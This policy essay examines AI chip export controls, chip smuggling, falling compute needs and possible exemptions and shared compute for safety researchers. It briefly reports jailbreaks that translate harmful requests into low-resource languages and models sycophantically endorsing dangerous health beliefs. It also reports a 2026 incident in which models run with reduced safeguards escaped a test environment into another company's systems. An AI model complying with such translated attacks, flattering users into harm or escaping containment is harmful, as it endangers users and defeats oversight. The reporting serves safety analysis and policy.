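When Belfield wrote in September 2024, most assessments put diversion at a "relatively small and insignificant" level, but that is no longer a safe assumption. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combined two calculations to reach its median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. One started from court cases and press reports, corrected for false allegations and undetected smuggling, and gave about 530,000. The other multiplied the number of sellers in China by their likely sales and gave about 700,000. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected, and Epoch AI allows for anything between 10% and 80%.

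An earlier estimate was lower but just as uncertain. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces and estimated the 2024 total at about 140,000 chips.

Training a model with 10^26 operations takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, so 660,000 would be enough for 22 such runs at once. But those chips are spread among many buyers, few of whom could assemble a cluster of 29,000. Smuggled chips can also cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. The controls have therefore raised China's costs, and without them its companies would probably have bought more. However, Barnett points out that smuggled chips leave no accurate record, so the controls also make part of China's stock harder to count, which is a problem for an argument that relies on counting chips.

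The best-known current case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centres in Malaysia. Epoch AI cites reports that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, about 50,000 more than Nvidia found at its sites. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said jointly that Commerce began investigating in 2024 and inspected the company with Singaporean officials in June 2025. Justice then took the lead. The departments announced no charges against the company. Their statement came out three days before BIS's new licence requirement took effect for Singapore and Malaysia. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked whether officials halted the inquiry.

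Large companies account for most of the chips in the known cases. Epoch AI lists alleged diversions totalling about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and the two largest, including Megaspeed's, make up 89% of that. A university order for 64 H100s is about 0.02% of the total. However, big cases may be easier to detect. A smuggler could also try to avoid detection by placing many small orders, although filling a 29,000-chip cluster would take more than 450 orders of 64.

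C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions had obtained at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. This is a fair argument against exempting a buyer merely because it is a university, but it is little evidence against a university in São Paulo that has no such ties.

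Pressure on one source of chips can also shift demand to another. Gomes argues that restricting access without supervised alternatives moves activity to places where nobody can audit it. Before November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent large numbers of chips in Malaysia, where the provider knew its customer and could see how many chips it used. If the new rule ends that arrangement, the company may turn to smuggled or Chinese chips. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection by the market research firm TrendForce that domestic chips will take half of China's AI chip market in 2026. These chips still cannot replace Nvidia's. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could be only about 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory.

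### Falling compute needs

Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, by 3-fold to 60-fold per year in the estimates Barnett cites. For both ends of that range, the table shows how many H100s could train, in 100 days, a model as capable as one that would take 10^26 operations today.

| Years from now | H100s needed if compute falls 3-fold a year | H100s needed if it falls 60-fold a year |
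|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 9,700 | 480 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 8 |
| 3 | 1,100 | Less than 1 |
| 4 | 360 | Less than 1 |

On these figures, the 757 H100s that a foreign data centre may provide to Chinese customers without a licence would become enough to train the model between 11 months and a little over three years from now. The 60-fold rate is unlikely to hold for years, but even the slower rate would make today's limit too high within a few years if its purpose is to keep models below a fixed level of ability.

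Two findings suggest that large clusters will remain important. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that progress at the frontier came mainly from more compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold over the period studied, while improvements shared across the industry made training only 7.5 times as efficient. Far below the frontier, however, the compute needed for modest abilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some of the biggest improvements save much more at large scale than at small scale, so a group with 757 chips would gain less than the table suggests.

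The strength of the nonproliferation case therefore depends on which danger a government is worried about. A military advantage comes from being ahead, and chip controls can help preserve it as long as the best models need the most chips. Helping an amateur make a pathogen, however, requires a fixed level of skill. Once a frontier model reaches that level, models trained on smaller clusters will reach it later, and chip controls can only delay this.

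A country can also skip most of the training by starting from an existing model. Chinese developers publish open-weight models that trail the best closed ones by some months, and anyone in any tier can download them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning a model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train it. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, 1% would take 757 H100s about 39 days. A limit on training compute would not stop developers from copying a stronger model's abilities through distillation or getting more out of a finished model by letting it compute for longer, both of which the same paper warns about.

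### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Supporters of the controls also argue that a lead gives developers time to be careful. A company with a year's lead can delay a release for more tests, but one with a rival only weeks behind may lose its place if it does. Anthropic argues that stricter controls on chips and distillation could give the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and that this would help their efforts to discuss safety with Chinese experts. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would also gain commercially. The present lead is probably shorter. EconoTimes reports that a group of US senators cited estimates of six to nine months in a letter of 12 November 2026.

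Chips alone may not secure a long lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage in compute at about tenfold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year, a country with a tenth of the leader's compute can reach the leader's current capabilities in about two years, even if it never buys another chip. If it falls 60-fold a year, catching up to that level would take less than seven months.

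The export rules don't require the leader to use its lead for safety, and ordinary safety measures may not take much of that lead. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would change the race by only 1% or 2%. A long pause in development would use up far more of the lead, but most people who propose one want China to pause as well, under a treaty. The controls could help or harm the prospects of such a treaty. The United States could offer to relax them if China accepted verification, as Belfield suggests. But they have also angered the Chinese government, which called the November 2026 rule "economic coercion".

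### Languages and harms that few people test

The strongest evidence for the critics comes from studies of languages with little text to train on. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, reports that translating harmful requests into such languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for widely used languages. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the figures do not describe current models, but the review reports the same pattern in newer work. In a study of 12 Indian languages, safety declined steadily as the amount of available text fell.

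The tests can mislead people who do not know the language. In the Indian study, requiring replies in a rigid data format made models seem to refuse more often but did not stop the attacks. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) argues that multilingual benchmarks check only whether a model refuses, so they miss a model that goes along with a user's dangerous belief, for example that a herbal tea can replace insulin. A model may also write so badly in a language that an evaluator cannot tell a safety failure from poor grammar. Native speakers are much better able to notice either problem.

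*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues that the model represents a request as harmful internally but fails to act on this by refusing. The paper has a single author, who used open-weight models and existing benchmarks. This kind of work does not require access to a leading company's private models, so a university in Nairobi or Dhaka could take it up.

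These results show that models are less safe in languages that few safety researchers speak, but not that chip rules are the cause. None of the studies tests whether hiring more local researchers would close the gap. Buyers in Kenya have never needed a US licence under the rules enforced so far, yet the country is as exposed to model failures in Kiswahili as it would be under stricter rules.

Some harms also get little attention inside the leading countries. *Whose Safety?* (2026) compared mainstream AI research venues with three that specialise in ethics. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, and 97% of all the safety papers it confirmed appeared at mainstream venues. The four machine learning venues that publish most safety research carried 3,307 safety and ethics papers, of which only 30 focused on race. Racial harm is a familiar subject to American researchers,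 so being near the big AI companies does not guarantee that anyone studies a problem.

Where researchers work seems to influence what they study. *Whose fairness?* (2026) examined research on AI bias from 52 countries and found that topics differed by country, though the association was only weak to moderate. First authors in the United States wrote 337 of the papers (48.7%), compared with 51 for China, 47 for Britain, 39 for Germany and 20 for India. If Indian researchers wrote a larger share, the field would probably study somewhat different biases, but the data cannot show which ones.

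### Where safety researchers work

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, counts English-language safety articles with at least one author in a given country. Its figures for 2019 to 2024 allow a rough comparison:

| Country | Safety articles | Growth, 2019 to 2024 | Highly cited articles | Share of the country's articles that are highly cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
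| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 1,643 | 14% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 916 | 14% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 264 | 10% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 313 | 13% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 100 | 4% |

The United States accounts for 21% of all articles and 30% of the highly cited ones. In an older count, Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research*, 58% of top-cited articles had at least one American author, so the size of the US lead depends a good deal on the method. Both counts exclude articles without an English title or abstract, which probably lowers China's share.

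Chip controls explain little of this pattern. Chinese buyers needed a licence and Indian buyers did not, yet Chinese articles were more than three times as likely as Indian ones to be highly cited. Germany and Britain could buy freely and still produced about a fifth as much as the United States. This supports the reply that expertise gathers around the leading companies and universities regardless of export rules. The data also include several years before the first controls, which came in October 2022. Output grew more slowly in the United States than in the other four countries, so by this measure the field was becoming less concentrated.

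The count's definition of safety is broad enough to include more than 50,000 articles, many of which must have needed no advanced chips. Fewer people work on the dangers of frontier models, and they may be more concentrated than these figures suggest.

Singapore had 165 highly cited safety articles, a large number for its size and more than India had. Nanyang Technological University, which hosts Singapore's safety institute, ranked ninth in the world with 75. Tsinghua University in Beijing came first with 145, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences was eighth. Three of the ten organisations with the most highly cited safety articles are in countries where buyers now need a US licence for advanced chips.

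Concentration may also draw researchers away from other countries. Someone who wants to study models before their release has good reason to move to London or San Francisco, and waiting months for chips gives students in other countries another reason to leave. These counts don't track individual researchers, so the argument rests on incentives. Some of those incentives would exist without chip rules, because the leading companies offer high salaries as well as access to their models.

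Nonproliferation advocates can see an advantage in a small field. Barnett observes that relatively few people can advance frontier AI, so a government would find it hard to recruit them into a secret programme without anyone noticing. He is referring to researchers who make models more capable, but many of them also have the skills that safety research needs.

### Depending on a few companies and one government

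An evaluator that relies on a developer's goodwill for access, as Britain's institute does, has a reason to avoid offending the developer. But there is no public evidence that an institute has softened a finding to keep its access, and Britain's has published unflattering results about American models.

Dependence on one government is easier to document. Woodward and Rogoyski call access to frontier models a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, regardless of alliances, and the loss of Fable 5 in June 2026 supports their claim. Buying chips gives a laboratory more security because the chips it already owns keep working, but future supplies remain uncertain. On 20 November 2026, a day after the new rule took effect, President Trump said his administration was not letting data centres go abroad because China would end up with them. According to EconoTimes, he promised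 penalties without giving details and said he had not briefed his own officials.

Defenders of concentration reply that dangerous tests belong in a few secure places. If more laboratories ran hacking agents with the safeguards off, an agent would be more likely to escape, and inspectors can check five sites more thoroughly than fifty. But the best-equipped organisations have also failed to contain their tests. In July 2026, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, OpenAI ran several of its most capable models with reduced safeguards in what it thought was an isolated environment, and the models broke into the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who set up the test. They think any organisation can practise containment on its own infrastructure without owning a frontier model.

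Agreements could give researchers access to models without chip exports. A Brazilian institute could send its tests to a developer's data centre and get the results back, so the United States would have no hardware to track abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of this kind. Their value would depend on whether they bound the US government, which in June 2026 overrode the arrangements Anthropic had made with foreign partners.

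Another objection concerns legitimacy. Belfield concedes that critics may see a Secure Chips Agreement, like the NPT, as unfairly allowing some countries a dangerous capability and denying it to others. This matters because the controls rely on other governments' help. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical essay, says the first US measures dragged Japan and the Netherlands into the contest with China, and that both still resist parts of them. The NPT has lasted despite its inequality, and nearly every country has joined it. However, its members agreed to its terms, whereas the US set the terms of chip access for Singapore and Brazil.

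### Where the aims conflict

Most safety research conflicts little with nonproliferation. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 operations as a ceiling that regulators often propose for a training run. Each model in O'Brien and colleagues' data-filtering study took 0.3% of that. Even a strict global limit on training would not have affected their work, nor would Belfield's agreement, which concerns large quantities of chips. The risk of dangerous training does not justify the burden of a licence requirement that starts at one chip. BIS can defend that requirement only as a precaution against diversion, and small buyers account for a small part of the diversion in known cases.

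The conflict would grow if regulators lowered their limits to keep up with better training methods. If BIS divided its limit of 757 H100s by three each year, then after about 19 months the limit would fall below the 128 chips that O'Brien and colleagues used at once, and after three years it would be 28. BIS has announced no such plan. But a compute limit meant to prevent a fixed level of danger will eventually be either too high to do so or low enough to restrict ordinary research.

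Some safety questions need frontier-scale experiments now, such as whether data filtering still works at 10^26 operations. The unfiltered model in such a test could be as dangerous as any other frontier model. On the nonproliferation view, very few groups should be able to train it, and very few can afford to regardless.

Model weights are the hardest case because the number of chips hardly matters. Interpretability researchers studying the strongest closed models would learn most from a copy of the weights. But each laboratory that held a copy would be another place where someone could steal it, and the thief could run it on a cluster no larger than those safety researchers use.

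## Exemptions and shared access for safety researchers

Most safety projects need so few chips that regulators could exempt them without also exempting frontier training runs. Governments have faced similar problems before. In the 1990s the United States limited exports of fast computers by country tier and had to keep raising the limits. In 2013 about forty governments agreed to control exports of hacking software, then took four years to exempt the people who report security flaws.

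### The computer tiers of the 1990s

In January 1996 the Clinton administration created four country tiers for exports of high-performance computers, whose speed it measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), buyers in Tier 1, which included Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. Tier 2 buyers needed one only above 10,000 MTOPS. That tier included South America and the ASEAN countries of Southeast Asia, and therefore all five countries added by the November 2026 rule. In Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, the limit was 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones. Buyers in Tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea, could buy almost nothing.

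The civilian limit for Tier 3 then rose five times in six years:

| Announced | Civilian limit in Tier 3 (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

This is a 27-fold increase, or a doubling about every 15 months. Nvidia's data centre chips have doubled in speed at nearly the same pace, every 17 months. Without the increases, the controls would have covered ordinary office computers, since new desktops ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS by 2004.

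Higher limits greatly reduced the paperwork. *Export Controls* (1998), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the government issued 395 computer export licences in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997. But it also found weak evidence for the new limits. Officials had relied on a Stanford University study that called slower machines "uncontrollable" without supporting data, and they had not assessed what countries such as China could do with the faster ones. Exporters also had to judge for themselves whether a buyer was civilian or military. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to breaking export law and paid an $8.5 million fine after 17 computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

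Later reviews were also critical. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for a more thorough analysis of the increase to 190,000 MTOPS, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the president's case for the next change did not fully meet the legal requirements.

Congress had tightened the system in the meantime. From 1998, exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before they sent a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to Tier 3, and officials had ten days to object. The government also had to inspect these computers after delivery, and by January 2002 it had a backlog of about 700 inspections. The 1998 review had already noted that inspectors could confirm where a computer was but not how its owner used it.

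The comparison with AI chips is imperfect. The government raised the old limits to keep up with what companies were selling, not to help researchers. Buyers could get around a limit on computers by linking cheap processors that were not subject to export controls. The AI rules apply to individual chips, and a laboratory that cannot buy Nvidia's chips has few good substitutes.

### India's supercomputers

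India is the usual example of a country that built its own computers after being refused foreign ones. According to the simple version in C-DAC's presentation *Supercomputing in India*, India tried to buy an American supercomputer for weather forecasting in the mid-1980s, but the United States denied the sale. The Indian government then founded C-DAC, the state computing centre, in 1988 to build one.

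Washington had agreed to release the Cray XMP-14 and was withholding only the larger XMP-24, according to a ministerial answer to the upper house of India's parliament (Rajya Sabha, *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A*, 1987). The minister added that the two used identical processors and that the smaller one met India's needs. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the United States barred the use of the XMP-14 for space and nuclear research and kept it under direct American security until 1994. Patnaik's *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East* attributes the domestic programme to delays in getting the Cray and to India's confidence in its own engineers.

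C-DAC received 375 million rupees, about $12 million, for three years. In 1991 it delivered the PARAM 8000, which linked 256 processors. Its peak speed was a billion operations per second, but it reached only 100 to 200 million in real applications. Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993) put the investment at 370 million rupees, at a time when an advanced Cray cost up to 300 million. India therefore got a working design and a staff of about 200 for a little more than the price of one Cray. By 1996 C-DAC had sold 30 machines, four of them abroad.

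Scientists who used the Indian machines had to spend time adapting their programs. A former C-DAC engineer told Martin and Raghuram that a weather program written for the Cray had given inexact results on PARAM. By then he worked for Cray's parent company, and C-DAC's director disputed the claim. But even India's main nuclear research centre, which had built its own parallel computer, was planning to buy a Cray for high-speed work.

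India's C-DAC designed its own supercomputer and wrote more than a million lines of software, but it imported the processors. A university in Singapore or São Paulo could not do the same with AI chips, because US law now controls the processors themselves. China, which makes its own chips, is a closer parallel. However, a Singaporean laboratory can rent H100s over the internet, which India's weather forecasters could not do with a Cray in 1987.

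### The exemption for security researchers

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of governments that agree on which goods to control and then each write their own export rules. In 2013, Britain and France persuaded the other members to add controls related to "intrusion software", after the Arab Spring drew attention to repressive governments using Western products to spy on dissidents. Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, explains that the term covers software that evades monitoring or defeats a computer's protections, and then extracts data or changes how a program runs. The members controlled the products that operate or deliver intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

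Security researchers use the same technology. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher often writes a small program that exploits it and sends the program to the company that can fix the flaw. When BIS proposed its version of the controls in 2015, it indicated that sending such an exploit abroad, or giving it to a foreign national, could require a licence. The proposal included no exception for research. Security companies, independent researchers and the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation objected, and BIS withdrew it.

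In December 2016 the United States failed to persuade the other 40 members to narrow the Wassenaar text, but they agreed to do so a year later. A member of the American team wrote in The Hill that the aim was to prevent "unintended consequences, especially any that would disrupt internet defenses".

The 2017 text exempts technology that people share to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. It also limits the control on software to products designed for command and control of intrusion software, and it lets governments check that users of the exemptions qualify. Hinck notes that the changes may not protect legitimate security tools with other uses. Applying the exemptions also required further explanation, and BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) include a question about how disclosure affects the technology's legal classification.

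The exemption protects an activity regardless of who carries it out, so independent researchers can use it as well as large companies. A similar exemption could protect foreign researchers who use a hosted AI model to find and report dangerous behaviour. It would work less well for chips, because a researcher sends an exploit for one stated purpose, while a chip lasts for years and its owner can quickly switch it from testing a model to training one for an army.

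Changing the chip rules should also be easier, because BIS does not need 40 other governments to agree. The November 2026 rule is already in force, unlike the rule that the 2015 comments stopped, but researchers who comment on it can still point to a case in which BIS changed course.

### Exempting small orders and research buyers

An exemption from the chip licence requirement would help a Singaporean university that has money for chips. It would not help a Kenyan university, which needs no licence but may lack the money, and it would not give either university access to a closed model.

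BIS could bring back the small-order exception it dropped in November 2026, with a lower limit. An annual allowance of 3.2 million TPP would cover about 200 H100s, more than the 128 that O'Brien and colleagues used in their data-filtering study. Every small buyer would benefit, including companies that do no research. The exporter would check the buyer and report the sale to BIS.

Smugglers could abuse the exception by ordering through front companies, though they would need about 145 of them to fill a frontier-scale cluster. BIS could make this harder by applying the limit to each buyer's ultimate parent company and comparing buyers' names across exporters. It should not rely on exporters alone, since the 1998 review found that their reports on computer sales were incomplete. The old ten-day notice rule would be a reasonable compromise because BIS could stop a suspicious order before the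 chips left, and a doctoral student would wait days instead of months.

The limit would also need regular review, because faster chips would be a reason to raise it, as faster computers were in the 1990s, and better training methods a reason to lower it.

BIS could instead exempt a list of universities and safety institutes in Singapore, Brazil and the other three added countries, as it has already done for other buyers. A rule in the Federal Register (2026), in effect since 10 July, gives the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies licence-free access to advanced computing items. That exemption follows an agreement between the US and UAE governments and does not depend on research.

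Such a list could carry conditions. For sales to China, the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires the recipient to show that it has sufficient security procedures. It also requires an independent laboratory in the United States to verify the chip's performance. A university could promise to keep the chips in a named building, record who uses them and ask permission before reselling them.

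The list should name specific institutions, because an academic name doesn't rule out military research. In 1997 a distributor in Hong Kong allegedly sold an American computer without a licence to the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology, which McLoughlin and Fergusson describe as a weapons research facility of the Chinese military. The computer was returned to the United States that November. But a named list favours well-known institutions and leaves out new nonprofits unknown in Washington, which the small-order exception would serve better.

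### Chips that can prove where they are

BIS could also drop the licence requirement for chips that report their own location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how this could work. A server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond means that the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. A reply that fast to a server in Singapore would therefore rule out Shenzhen, but not southern Malaysia. The weak point is that a thief who extracted the key could make another device answer from the approved place.

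If the owner lets them in, inspectors can check where chips are without new technology, by counting them and installing cameras. That may be practical for a few research clusters, but the backlog of 2002 suggests that the government would struggle to inspect thousands.

Proving how someone uses a chip is harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 review of 20 proposed mechanisms, notes that the H100 already counts its operations and network traffic. But the owner can access those counters through the chip's built-in software, so they are weak evidence if the owner is dishonest. Tamper-resistant meters might take up less than 1% of the chip's area, but the review cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop them and four more years to deploy them widely. If work had begun in April 2026, they would become common between late 2031 and 2034.

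Scher and Thiergart suggest a cheaper method that would suit safety research unusually well. A group of chips, 128 in their example, would have fast connections to each other but a very slow one to the outside. The group could run a model that answers users' questions, because text takes up little data, but it could not efficiently join other groups in one large training run. A university could use such a group to train models like those of O'Brien and colleagues. Someone would still have to check that nobody had added faster cables.

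None of these methods can identify safety research. In cooperative tests, software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power and network use. But training a deceptive model to study deception produces much the same signs as training one to deploy it. Hardware checks can therefore support an exemption based on location or quantity, but not one based on a researcher's motives.

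### Public and shared compute

Universities outside the listed countries mostly lack money, and public compute addresses that directly. The existing schemes mainly serve each government's own researchers:

- **United States:** The National AI Research Resource pilot, which began in January 2024, gives free time on public supercomputers and company clouds. Applicants must work in the United States, so a foreign researcher needs an American partner. Safe and trustworthy AI was an early priority of the pilot.
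- **India:** The national programme's price of about $0.75 per GPU-hour would bring the compute for one of O'Brien and colleagues' models down from $39,000 to about $12,000. The scheme is for Indian users.
- **European Union:** The EU had selected 19 "AI factories" by October 2025, most of them built around public supercomputers. Small companies can use them free of charge, and one route offers up to 50,000 GPU-hours, enough to train three of those models. Researchers in the EU can apply too, so a Polish university is eligible and a Kenyan one generally is not.
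- **Britain:** The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which started in July 2025 with £15 million, offers grants of up to £1 million and cloud credits for safety research. It accepts applicants from abroad and awarded its first grants in early 2026.

The British fund is the only one of the four dedicated to safety research, and the best model for helping researchers abroad. It is unclear how much safety work the Indian and European schemes have produced. Their operators could clarify this by asking applicants whether their projects concern safety and publishing the computing hours they award.

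Countries could also pool their chips. *Compute as Power* (Connerly, 2026) reports that speakers at a Duke University event proposed this for poorer countries, which could together afford more computing power than any could alone. Five universities with money for 16 H100s each could together buy 80, enough to run Kimi K3 at full precision. They would have to keep the chips in one place, because the model needs fast connections between them. If they put the chips in Kenya, the purchase would not require a country-based US licence, and a Brazilian member could log in without one.

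Connerly points out that members of a pool would have to agree on who may join, what each contributes and who goes first when demand exceeds supply. Otherwise the largest contributor could end up deciding everything. A fixed share of hours for each member would prevent that, but it would leave chips idle when a member had nothing to run. The members could lend unused hours to each other and keep a public record of the loans.

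The operator of a shared cluster can do most of the checking, since it already records chip-hours, the hardware in use and network traffic for billing. A dishonest member could still hand its account to an outsider. Gomes argues that subsidised, monitored clouds would keep more activity where someone can audit it, although people who want to evade the rules would stay away. The subsidy matters because researchers have little reason to accept monitoring if an unmonitored provider charges the same.

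### Access to the models

Researchers can study the internals of a large open-weight model without having the chips to run it. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a service run from Northeastern University in Boston and funded by the US National Science Foundation, keeps such models running on shared machines. A researcher submits a short program specifying which of the model's internal values to record or change, and receives the results. The service has hosted models as large as Llama 3.1 405B, which saves interpretability researchers the cost of the chips needed to run them. It adds little risk, because anyone can download the same weights. But it depends on American public funding, and it cannot host models whose developers keep the weights private.

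A developer could offer a similar service for a closed model. Scher and Thiergart describe trusted execution environments, sealed parts of a processor that run only code both sides have approved. The researcher would never hold a copy of the weights, and the developer would not see the researcher's test questions. The system could also confirm that the researcher is testing the same model the public uses. However, the developer would have to limit how many internal numbers leave the sealed environment, since enough of them could help someone copy the model. Scher and Thiergart also warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

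Companies already have simpler programmes for outside researchers. OpenAI has offered up to $1,000 in model credits, and Anthropic gives free credits for safety research. A thousand dollars would pay for one typical run of an agent benchmark, but only 3% of a run of the 77-task benchmark with GPT-6 Astra. Credits reduce the cost of ordinary use but don't let researchers use a model with its safeguards off. Britain's institute gets closer access through agreements with developers, but few universities could negotiate such agreements.

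Researchers who test safeguards also risk losing their accounts, because their requests look like misuse. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour", under which companies would promise not to suspend or sue people who test models in good faith and report what they find. The proposal closely resembles the Wassenaar exemption for disclosure. An attacker could pose as a researcher, so the proposal would let independent reviewers, such as universities, approve applicants. Companies could also require researchers to report a serious flaw privately before publishing it.

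A company's promise cannot override a government order like the one that cut off Fable 5 in June 2026. The Commerce Department took only two weeks to exempt more than 100 American institutions from part of that order. With the developers' agreement, it could prepare a list of exemptions for foreign safety institutes and universities now, so that their tests could continue during the next emergency.
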